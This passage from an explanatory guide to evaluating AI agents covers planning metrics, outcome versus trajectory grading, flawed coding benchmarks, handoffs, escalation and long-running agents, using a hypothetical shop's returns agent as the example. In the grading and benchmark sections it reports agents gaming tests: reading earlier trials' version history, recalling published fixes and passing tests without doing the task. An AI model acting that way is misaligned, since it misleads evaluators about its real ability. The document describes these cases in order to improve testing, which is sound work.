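The newest version, *τ*³-bench, leaves more room for improvement. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the highest of the four scores on LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* in June 2026, at 72.9%, although later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 may do better.

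The tasks that still distinguish good agents from mediocre ones therefore seem to be those with several turns, shared control or changing information. The shop should test its refund agent less on requests like "refund order 1041" and more on customers who change their minds halfway through, leave out the order number or ask for refunds that the policy forbids.

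## Planning agents and the quality of plans and paths

A plan is a sequence of actions that turns a starting state into one that meets a goal, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, define it. A planning agent has to find that sequence itself. For the customer who is returning three items from two orders, a good plan might have six steps:

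1. Look up both orders.
2. Check that the other size is in stock.
3. Recalculate the price of the discounted set.
4. Book a courier for before Friday.
5. Reserve the exchange.
6. Pay the refund.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 need only the order details, so the agent can do them in any order. Step 5 depends on step 2. Step 6 depends on step 3 for the amount and on step 4 because the shop does not pay until it has a courier booking.

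A tester can measure four things about such a run:

| Question | Metric |
|---|---|
| Is the plan valid, and does it meet the constraints? | Plans that meet every constraint ÷ all plans |
| Does the agent follow it? | Planned steps carried out ÷ planned steps |
| Does the agent revise it when facts change? | Changes handled properly ÷ changes introduced |
| How far did a failed run get? | Milestones reached ÷ milestones required |

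These need separate scores because an agent can follow a bad plan faithfully, or write a good one and then ignore it.

### Validity and constraints

Researchers often use a formal language to specify a planning problem's objects, possible actions, starting state and goal. A program can then check a plan by applying its actions one at a time. The plan is invalid if an action is impossible when the program reaches it, or if the final state doesn't meet the goal.

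Researchers have used PlanBench, a benchmark of such problems, to argue that language models can't plan. Its block-stacking tasks have at most 5 blocks and can each be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Current models have nearly solved PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench datasets. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but with the paper's planning framework it solved every task in three of the datasets and over 90% in the fourth.

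Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 but GPT-5 solved only 152, so some models depend on familiar words more than others.

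These tasks supply every relevant fact and accept any valid plan, however long. A returns agent has to look up the facts, and its customer cares which valid plan it picks. TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent searches databases and writes a multi-day itinerary, is closer to the returns agent's task. Its final pass rate counts a plan only if it meets 8 commonsense constraints and 5 hard ones, according to *HiMAP-Travel* (2026). If an agent met each of the 13 constraints 95% of the time, independently, it would pass only 0.95^13, or about 51%, of tasks.

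The first TravelPlanner agents did far worse than that, and one built on GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of tasks. *TriFlow* (2025) reports a 91.1% pass rate on the 180 validation tasks. It used GPT-4o, an old model, so much of the gain probably came from its scaffold, which refines a draft plan up to eight times.

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made travel planning hard for agents again by adding needs that the traveller doesn't state, such as the facilities a disabled guest requires. GPT-5.6 produced a fully acceptable plan for 46.2% of the 533 solvable trips, and the median across the 15 agents was 6.6%. GPT-5.6 met the unstated needs in 46.3% of the trips that had any, compared with at least 86.7% for every other kind of constraint.

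Scoring uses a fixed table of the facilities each type of traveller needs, so it requires no LLM judge. Qi and colleagues provide a reference solution that earns full marks for every task. These solutions prove that a perfect score is possible, but they don't show that a sensible travel agent would think of everything in the table.

TREK also has 267 impossible trips, which the agent should refuse to plan, giving the correct cause, such as the budget. The shop should include impossible requests in its tests too. If no courier is free before Friday, the agent should tell the customer, because booking one for Saturday without saying so breaks a constraint.

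### Following a plan and revising it

If the agent carries out five of its six planned steps, its adherence is 5/6, or about 83%. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a related metric, step success rate, the share of a plan's steps that run successfully.

High adherence can be bad when circumstances change. Suppose the courier cancels after the agent has written its plan. An agent that pays the refund anyway follows the plan more closely than one that stops to find another courier. The tester should count a departure from the plan as a fault only if nothing the agent learned during the run justified it.

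Some agents choose each step after seeing the last result and never write a complete plan. The benchmark T-Eval evaluates these agents by comparing their next tool call with the expected one at each point in the run.

To measure revision, a tester can change a fact partway through a trial. If the courier slot disappears in 20 trials and the agent responds properly in 14, it scores 70%. The shop has to define "properly" beforehand, for instance as finding another slot before Friday or, if there is none, asking the customer, without issuing a refund in the meantime. It should also run trials in which nothing changes, because an agent that constantly rewrites its plan would score well on the first set alone.

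### Comparing task graphs

A task graph represents a plan as nodes, which are the steps, and edges, which are arrows from each step to those that depend on it. Gabriel, Ahmad and Jeyakumar (2024), in *Advancing Agentic Systems*, compare an agent's graph with a reference graph. Node F1 and edge F1 apply the usual precision and recall to steps and arrows. Graph edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one graph into the other. Their structural similarity index combines both parts:

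SSI = (node label similarity + edge F1) / 2

The reference graph for the multi-item return has six nodes and six edges: 1→2, 1→3, 1→4, 2→5, 3→6 and 4→6. Suppose the agent's plan contains the same six steps but takes the refund amount directly from the original order, so it has 1→6 instead of 3→6. Node label similarity is 1.00. Five of the six edges are right, so edge F1 is 0.83 and the SSI is 0.92. The edit distance is 2, one deletion and one insertion. Despite these scores, the plan produces the wrong refund, because without 3→6 the agent refunds the old price for the discounted set.

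The index gives nodes and edges equal weight, which Gabriel and colleagues list among its limitations. They also found only a moderate correlation between the index and the quality of the final answer, 0.47 for tasks with sequential steps and 0.38 for tasks with parallel ones. Graph comparison can show developers which dependency an agent missed, but they shouldn't use it to decide whether the agent passes, especially because a valid plan may look quite different from the reference.

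### Progress and wasted steps

When most agents fail most tasks, a success rate doesn't distinguish between them. AgentBoard, an early agent benchmark, addressed this with a progress rate, which compares the agent's actual trajectory with the expected one. A simple version is the share of milestones completed. If the returns agent completes steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 but never finds a courier, its progress is 4/6 = 67%. If it stops after looking up the orders, its progress is 17%, although both runs have a success rate of zero.

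Anthropic recommends partial credit for the same reason, arguing that a support agent that verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. That is true when a run stops early without changing anything. But an agent that completes every step except the courier booking has made 83% progress and paid for goods that nobody will collect, so the shop would prefer an agent that failed at the start. Progress is useful for finding where runs fail, but the shop shouldn't average it into the success rate.

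Step efficiency measures waste in successful runs. Lassiter and Bent give a formula from research on navigation, success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ S_i × ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)

Here N is the number of runs, S_i is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest route, and p_i is the length of the route the agent took. For an agent that doesn't move through physical space, a tester can count tool calls instead of metres. If the shortest correct return takes 9 calls, and one run succeeds in 9 calls, another succeeds in 15 and a third fails, the SPL is (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.53.

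The shortest route has to include the compulsory checks. Otherwise, an agent can raise its score by not verifying the customer's identity.

### Compounding error

A common argument against long plans is that small errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability p and a run needs n steps, the run succeeds with probability p^n. At 98% per step, a 50-step run succeeds about 36% of the time (0.98^50).

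The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from one. The last assumption matters a great deal, because if the agent notices and repairs a share c of its errors before they do damage, the chance of success over 50 steps rises to [1 − 0.02 × (1 − c)]^50.

| Errors repaired | Effective success per step | Success over 50 steps |
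|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 36% |
| Half | 99.0% | 61% |
| 80% | 99.6% | 82% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 90% |

This is slightly generous, because repairs take extra steps and can go wrong themselves.

Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on 90% of requests but misunderstands the other 10% and gets a fifth of their steps wrong. Its average is still 98% per step, yet it completes about 90% of 50-step runs, instead of the 36% expected if errors were independent. The completion rate can also be lower than expected if an early mistake makes later steps harder. A tester therefore can't work out the success rate of long runs from the average success of single steps, and has to run the long tasks.

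Corrêa and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a fixed 2% error rate per step. At that rate, a plan of more than 200 steps would be valid less than 2% of the time, yet several models wrote valid plans of that length, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps. These are the longest successes among many attempts, and some tasks repeat the same few actions. The models could also reason at length and correct drafts before answering. Even so, the per-step error rate on those tasks must have been far below 2%.

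The returns agent has less chance to correct its errors because it acts as it goes along. It can detect a search that returns an error and try again. But a refund of the wrong amount produces an ordinary confirmation, and the money has gone by the time anyone notices. The shop should count repaired errors separately for each kind of action, because an agent that fixes 90% of its errors may fix almost none of those that cost money. A check just before the payment would help more than improving the agent's general ability to recover.

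### The dispute over outcome and trajectory grading

The database checks on the refund agent are outcome grading, whereas trajectory grading scores the steps. Anthropic generally prefers outcome grading. It finds tests that require specific tool calls in a set order too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers didn't expect.

An outcome test can also be too rigid. In a *τ*²-bench task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test, although Anthropic thinks the model's solution was better for the customer. The airline might disagree, which is a reason for a person to review such runs before scoring them.

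Researchers who analyse trajectories reply that a good result can hide problems in how the agent reached it. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, by Kapoor and colleagues, which includes automated analysis of agents' logs because agents often exploit shortcuts that benchmarks seldom detect or penalise. Anthropic reports that in some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. A grader that looked only at the finished work would have recorded an ordinary pass. Liu and Han also discovered the downloaded fixes in their early runs by examining what the models did.

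A trajectory can also show that an agent succeeded by luck or wasted steps. If the returns agent correctly guesses the new price of the discounted set, the database looks the same as if it had calculated the price, but guessing could give the next customer a wrong refund.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic objects to prescribing the path, but it tells developers to read many transcripts and not to trust a score until someone has done so. Its sample grader for a refund agent checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and it also requires an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and no more than ten turns. The two sides actually disagree about which features of a path are requirements and which are habits of the person who wrote the test. An identity check is a requirement, but looking up the stock before the courier is a habit, and a grader that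 requires that order will reject good runs.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Software tests also grade outcomes, and for two years the best-known example was SWE-bench Verified, whose tests the agent can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

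In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behavior that the problem description didn't specify. One description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.

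These figures imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5–10%. A flawless agent that failed all 82 would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

A model can pass a faulty test if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the description, and the model's written reasoning referred to the later software release that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce original repairs or details of the problem text from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

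OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% are broken, the top-scoring model must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests that barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete repair can pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

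Agents can also game a test by satisfying the grader without doing the task. They may do this, with or without anything like intent, by reading the history of earlier trials or recalling a published fix. Testers can reduce gaming by starting every trial from a clean copy, keeping solutions out of reach and writing new problems privately. These precautions don't help if the test doesn't check the parts of the task that matter.

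### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 code changes by AI models. The reviewers didn't know whether a model or a person had written each change. After adjusting for the reviewers' inconsistency, METR found that they would have refused to merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

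METR adjusts each model's merge rate by dividing it by 0.68, because maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written repairs that the projects had already merged. After this adjustment, the automatic tests gave scores about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers did. Some rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke different code or failed to fix the original fault.

METR also had maintainers review changes that had failed the tests, and they found wrongly rejected work on only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI deliberately audited problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. METR's models date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments, so newer agents may do better.

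Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around this standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) launched it in June in *Introducing FrontierCode*, asking whether a maintainer would merge the change. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task on problems from projects they maintain. A solution that fails any of their blocking criteria scores 0. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of all the criteria.

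Some criteria test thoroughness, which is whether the agent infers what it should do without being told. For example, if a request describes a fault in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same fault, a thorough agent fixes both. Many other benchmarks instead specify the task in great detail.

Of the eight models compared at launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%, and Kimi K3 scored lowest with 17.7%. Their scores span 28 points on version 2.0 but were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. The score is a weighted total, so 49.1% is not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge.

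The benchmark also has weaknesses. Cognition sells a product in the field it measures, and Epoch AI's page on the previous version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, is labelled "Not enough info". A maintainer's rubric may reflect personal taste, as METR's 68% suggests, so it's unclear how high a very good human programmer would score. The benchmark is still a better guide to whether an agent's work is usable than tests written for another purpose.

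### Grading the multi-item return

The shop can borrow blocking criteria. For the multi-item return, these could be the right refund based on a recalculated price, a courier booked before any payment, a collection time the customer has accepted, and no access to other customers' orders. The table compares this approach with two simpler graders on five possible runs.

| What the agent does | Final state only | Fixed sequence of calls | Blocking criteria |
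|---|---|---|---|
| Books the courier before it checks the stock | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Guesses the set's new price correctly | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Opens another customer's order, then completes the return | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Checks the stock fourteen times | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Finds no courier before Friday, and the customer agrees to Saturday | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Checking against the fixed sequence rejects all five runs, including three that the shop should be happy with. Checking only the final state misses the guess and the privacy breach, and it rejects the Saturday collection because the expected database has a booking before Friday.

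Weights can separate good from mediocre work among the runs that pass the blocking criteria. If a clear message to the customer is worth 0.6 and an efficient route 0.4, the run with fourteen stock checks scores at most 0.6. At first, a clerk should read every failure and a sample of the passes, because the shop's criteria won't cover every good or bad route.

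## Handoffs between agents and to people

A handoff is the transfer of a task, with its context, from one agent to another agent or to a person. The recipient takes over the task, whereas a tool call returns control to the calling agent with an answer. The returns agent makes a tool call if it asks a second agent to estimate the risk of fraud and then settles the claim itself. It makes a handoff if it transfers the customer with the third empty parcel to a fraud specialist, who settles the claim and writes to the customer. In parallel work, no agent takes over another's task. For example, two agents might each look up one order at the same time while a program combines their findings.

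Some researchers use "handoff" more broadly. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, also includes a subagent's report to the agent that called it, and the summary an agent writes for itself when its context window fills up. Information can get lost in the same way in all these cases, so the results are relevant here even where control returns to the caller.

A handoff can go wrong in at least five ways:

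| Problem | In the empty-parcel case | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | The case goes to the agent that books couriers | Handoffs to the right recipient ÷ all handoffs |
| Wrong moment | The agent pays the refund, then calls the specialist | Justified handoffs made before any irreversible action ÷ justified handoffs |
| Lost context | The specialist never hears about the two earlier claims | Necessary facts that reach the recipient ÷ necessary facts |
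| Repeated work | The specialist asks for the same photographs again | Recipient's steps − steps it needs with the full record |
| Nobody checks | The specialist relies on a wrong order number | Planted errors that the recipient catches ÷ planted errors |

These metrics cover only handoffs that happened. A tester also needs to know whether the agent hands over the right cases.

### Escalation as a detection problem

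Passing a case to a person is called escalation, and a tester can score it like a medical test for a rare disease. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 returns need a person. The agent escalates 80 returns, 40 of them correctly.

| | Needed a person | Did not need one |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 40 | 40 |
| Not escalated | 10 | 910 |

Precision is 40/80 = 0.50, so half of the escalations were unnecessary. Recall is 40/50 = 0.80, so the agent missed a fifth of the cases that needed a person. Its accuracy is (40 + 910)/1,000 = 95%, but an agent that never escalated would also score 95%.

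To fill in such a table, a tester needs a rule for what counts as an escalation. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into programs that check conversations, counts a reply that opens a ticket for a human specialist but not one that only gives the customer a phone number. A separate check decides whether the conversation warranted an escalation, and the reply passes if the two verdicts match. The shop should record the two verdicts separately to calculate precision and recall.

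Precision is easy to measure because clerks see every escalated case. The 10 missed cases are among 920 that no clerk saw, so a clerk who rereads 100 of those would find about one. The shop can estimate recall with less rereading by planting cases that it knows need a person.

Precision also depends on what share of cases need a person. A bank's triage agent in *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) had handoff precision and recall above 90%. Suppose an agent scored exactly 90% on both in a test where half the conversations needed a person. It would have escalated 10% of the conversations that didn't. Among the shop's 1,000 returns, the same agent would escalate 45 of the 50 that need a person and 95 of the other 950. Its precision would fall to 45/140 = 0.32. The shop should therefore test with a realistic mix of cases or correct the precision for the difference.

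### What each mistake costs

The right balance between precision and recall depends on the cost of each error. Suppose a clerk's review costs the shop £4, and a more cautious rule would escalate 200 returns and catch 48 of the 50.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | Total cost if a missed case costs £20 | Total cost if it costs £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate 80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | £520 | £1,320 |
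| Escalate 200 | 0.24 | 0.96 | £840 | £1,000 |

The cautious rule needs 120 more reviews, costing £480, to catch 8 more cases. It is worthwhile if a missed case costs more than £60. This calculation leaves out the effect on the clerks, who may stop reading carefully when three out of four escalations are unnecessary.

The same reasoning applies to a single return. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, call the cost of a review c_ℓ and the cost of a wrong action c_w. If the agent has probability p of being right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, so it should escalate whenever

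p < 1 − c_ℓ/c_w.

If a review costs £4, the agent should escalate when its confidence is below 80% if a mistake costs £20, and below 96% if a mistake costs £100. These thresholds assume that the reviewer is always right and that the agent's confidence matches its actual chance of being right.

Models don't follow this rule by default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction, saw it again, and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt included a hint with a known accuracy, so the researchers could find the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time. That threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, both from the same developer. Neither model would be cautious enough for returns where a mistake costs £100. Without the hint, models overestimated their own accuracy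 in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

Telling a model the costs can help. When GPT-5-mini was told that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, and also reasoned for longer, its share of correct decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Fine-tuning raised another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to 100%, but it had learned to calculate the expected cost from a hint that stated its accuracy. Without the hint, it made the correct decision about 84% of the time. A returns agent gets no such hint, so the shop would have to supply one, such as the agent's past success rate on similar returns.

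### Escalating too late

An agent can escalate the right case too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where workers could take over chats from an AI agent. When an algorithm called in a worker because the customer was already frustrated or sceptical, the takeover did much less to restore service quality. When workers stepped in on their own initiative before the algorithm did, they could resolve the problem and partly repair the customer's mood. Some of this difference may exist because the chats that reach the algorithm's threshold are probably harder. Even so, it suggests that the shop shouldn't use anger as its main trigger for escalation.

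An agent can also hand over to a stronger model mid-task. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as an optimal-stopping problem in which the agent keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy is to hand over when the estimate falls below a threshold that changes during the run. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) measures the benefit as the share of the quality gap between a cheap and an expensive model that the handoff recovers. If the cheap model alone scores 60, the expensive one scores 80, and a run that switches midway scores 70, the handoff recovers half of the gap.

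### What the recipient receives

Several studies from 2026 measure handoffs directly. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through a task and had six other models continue from the same point. The new model received either the most recent part of the transcript or an equally long structured record of facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. In 259 coding tasks where the first agent had come across relevant files, the structured record kept 93.0% of their locations on average, compared with 12.6% for the recent transcript.

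The benchmark also has 739 synthetic tasks that test whether the new model continues properly, for instance by respecting a choice the user has already made. GPT-5.4 did best:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Requirements met, on average | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| Recent transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Structured record | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
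| The correct current state | 98.3% | 85.3% |

The scores in the first column give partial credit, so they make these handoffs look much safer than they are. The gap between the last two rows shows that losing information is only part of the problem, because even a model with the complete history often misjudges what remains to be done.

The structured record's advantage is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Li and colleagues also required the reported order status to match, the record's lead in fully correct tasks became a deficit for five of the six models, although only one of these deficits was clearly larger than chance.

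Repeated work is sometimes merely wasteful. *Handoff Debt* (2026) measures the extra effort that a poor handoff causes when one coding agent takes over from another. If the fraud specialist needs 12 steps with the full record but 19 with a short note, the note's handoff debt is 7 steps. A repeated payment is more serious, and it can happen even when the recipient has the right information. Li and colleagues examined 19 tasks in which the handoff stated that the first agent had already changed a delivery address. With the structured record, the six models repeated the change in only 2 of 114 runs. The shop could prevent repeated refunds altogether if its payment function refused a second refund for the same item.

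Losses also build up over several handoffs. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules and compared one agent that played eight rounds with a chain of eight agents that each played one round and left a 300-character note for the next. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four. A chain that passed on the complete record did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm by itself. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. In the games with the greatest loss, letting the writer consult the full record recovered 70–82% of it with notes of the same length. Telling the writer to list its evidence or revise the old note made little difference.

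These games require agents to discover rules, whereas a returns agent mostly passes on facts it has looked up, so its losses may be smaller. Still, the remedy takes little effort. If a fraud case goes from the returns agent to a fraud agent and then to a clerk, the fraud agent should write its summary from the original conversation and order history, not from the returns agent's summary.

A tester also needs to distinguish failures caused by the handoff from failures caused by the recipient. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) does this for an agent that delegates coding to subagents. It counts a failure as a handoff loss if the delegating agent had a necessary detail but never passed it on, as an elicitation gap if the delegating agent never obtained the detail, and as an implementation error if the subagent had the detail and still got it wrong. Handoff losses affected 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). This is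 a lower bound because failures in which the detail reached the subagent only after it had written the code are counted as implementation errors.

### Why multi-agent systems fail

The best-known catalogue of such failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They collected 1,642 trajectories from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups:

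- System design accounts for 44.2% of failures. An agent may repeat a finished step or not know when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%. One agent may withhold information or ignore what another has told it.
- Verification accounts for 23.5%. The system may finish too early, or check its result badly or not at all.

Human annotators agreed closely on the types, with a kappa of 0.88, but this figure comes from only 15 trajectories. An LLM annotator agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.77.

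Only the second group necessarily involves more than one agent. A single agent can also repeat steps or skip a final check, so these percentages don't show how many failures the shop would avoid by using one agent. A run can fall into more than one group. If the returns agent omits the earlier claims and the fraud agent doesn't look for them, the run has both a communication failure and a verification failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run for this reason.

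### Finding the agent and the step

To repair a failed system, a developer has to know where the failure began. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. If a run has several such errors, they choose the earliest.

Suppose the returns agent leaves out a discount at step 3, the refund agent pays too much at step 7, and a checking agent approves the payment at step 9. Correcting any of these errors would have prevented the failure, so the definition selects the earliest, step 3. This makes sense for finding where a failure began, but the shop might gain more from fixing the checking agent, which could also catch other agents' mistakes.

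Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, has 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The researchers had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly splitting the log in two and choosing the half it thought contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent at fault, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, but its 14.2% accuracy was hardly better than the 11.6% average for random guessing.

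Newer models attribute failures more accurately. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 50.8% of the short logs (9 steps on average) and 35.7% of the long ones (29 steps on average). It named the right agent in 82.1% of the long logs. The long-log percentages are consistent with a test on only 28 logs, in which case each log would account for 3.6 points. A better procedure can help an older model almost as much. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o traced how information passed between steps and then considered which repair would have prevented the failure. It found the right step in 50.0% of the short, algorithm-generated logs and 32.8% of the long ones.

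An automatic verdict on a single failed return is therefore still unreliable, but the totals may be useful. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. If the verdicts attribute most of 200 failed returns to the refund agent, a clerk can start by reading those returns.

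### When several agents beat one

Comparisons between one agent and several are often unfair because the setups also differ in prompts, tools or computing budgets. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, kept these the same and changed only the model and the team structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that work separately, agents under an orchestrator that assigns and combines their work, agents that discuss as equals, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 260 configurations across up to nine models and six benchmarks.

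On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent, but the results varied widely. In financial analysis, an orchestrated team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Its agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations separately before the orchestrator combined the findings. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent. The single agent succeeded on 56.8% of tasks, the orchestrated team on 28.2% and the team of separate agents on 17.0%. One team assigned an agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the object, although only the last job needed an agent.

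Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but their results include exceptions on both sides of that threshold. On a benchmark of office tasks, the single agent scored 62.9% and the team of equals scored 66.4%. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored 34.4%, below that threshold, yet adding an orchestrator lowered the score to 27.8%. Their statistical model seems more useful for choosing a structure than for predicting a score, since it explains about 37% of the variation in new configurations but identifies the best structure for 87% of them.

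They also report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator that checks their work. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how much more often the team fails. A team's failure rate is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

The equal budgets also limit what the comparison can show. Each agent in a team had fewer rounds, so a company willing to pay for more tokens might see better results. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration.

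One agent is probably the better choice for the shop's multi-item returns. It already handles 62% of them alone, and many steps depend on earlier ones. A handoff is more likely to be worthwhile when the recipient has something the agent lacks, such as the authority to reject a claim.

### Whether a team is more autonomous

A system's level of autonomy depends on how much people have to do, so a multi-agent system can have the same level as a single agent even though it is more complicated and often takes on larger jobs. Kim and colleagues changed the number of agents without giving people any more or less to do, which means the systems' autonomy stayed the same throughout their experiment.

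In practice, too, each property can occur without the other. ExxonMobil's team of data-repair agents works under close supervision, while the calculator agent runs alone and unattended. Even a single agent's level can be ambiguous within a team, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another agent. A subagent that asks its orchestrator about every step would have low autonomy on their scale, while the whole system might run all night without human involvement.

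The claim is partly true. A team can be more capable than any of its members, as ExxonMobil's is, and may therefore receive more freedom. An added agent can also replace a person. If the shop replaces the clerk who approves large refunds with a checking agent, the system becomes more autonomous, but deleting the approval step would make it just as autonomous. If the clerk stays and the shop adds four more agents before that step, the system's autonomy doesn't change, although the tester has four more handoffs to check.

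## Long-running autonomous agents

An agent can handle every return correctly on its first day and still run the returns desk badly by the end of the month. For example, it may promise a customer a replacement kettle on the 3rd and have no record of the promise by the 20th. A test that gives the agent a clean database for each task and ends within an hour can't reveal this kind of failure. Over a long run, an agent depends on its own records, its aims can shift, its mistakes can go unnoticed for days, and staff see very little of its work.

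### What to measure over a month

Memory is probably the easiest of these to test. Mohammadi and colleagues list two metrics for it, factual recall accuracy and a consistency score that falls when an agent contradicts its earlier statements. Some test dialogues run to more than 600 turns, but an agent handling 200 returns a day could exceed that on its first day.

The shop could give the agent 40 facts in the first week, such as an agreed exception to the 14-day limit, and later create situations where it needs them. If the agent applies 38 of them the next day but only 29 three weeks later, its recall has fallen from 95% to about 73%. The tester shouldn't ask "What did we promise this customer?", because the question prompts the agent to look for a promise, and real customers may not mention it. Some of the facts should also change during the test, because an agent that still uses a customer's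 old address will send the return label to the wrong house.

A long run can also change what the agent is trying to achieve. Lassiter and Bent cover this under temporal coherence, the ability to stay logically consistent across memory, context and intent. Suppose the shop tells its agent to follow the policy and avoid needless refunds. After weeks of summarising its own notes, the agent may have kept the instruction to avoid needless refunds and lost most of the one to follow the policy.

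To detect such drift, a tester can put the same 50 borderline claims into the queue on day 1 and day 30, under different names. The tester also gives them to a fresh copy of the agent on day 30. Say the policy entitles 30 of the claimants to a refund. If the agent approves those 30 on day 1 but only 19 on day 30, while the fresh copy still approves all 30, then the agent's accumulated history has probably changed its decisions. Without the fresh copy, the shop could mistake a change in the underlying model for drift.

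Evaluations of long-running agents need to measure how long errors go undiscovered. The shop can plant 20 errors, such as a wrong price in the product list, and record how long each one takes to find. Suppose the agent or a clerk finds 8 after an hour and 5 after a day, and nobody finds the other 7. The average delay for the 13 discovered errors is (8 × 1 + 5 × 24)/13, or about 10 hours, but this understates the problem because it leaves out the 7 worst cases. The share found within a day, 13/20 = 65%, counts all 20 errors.

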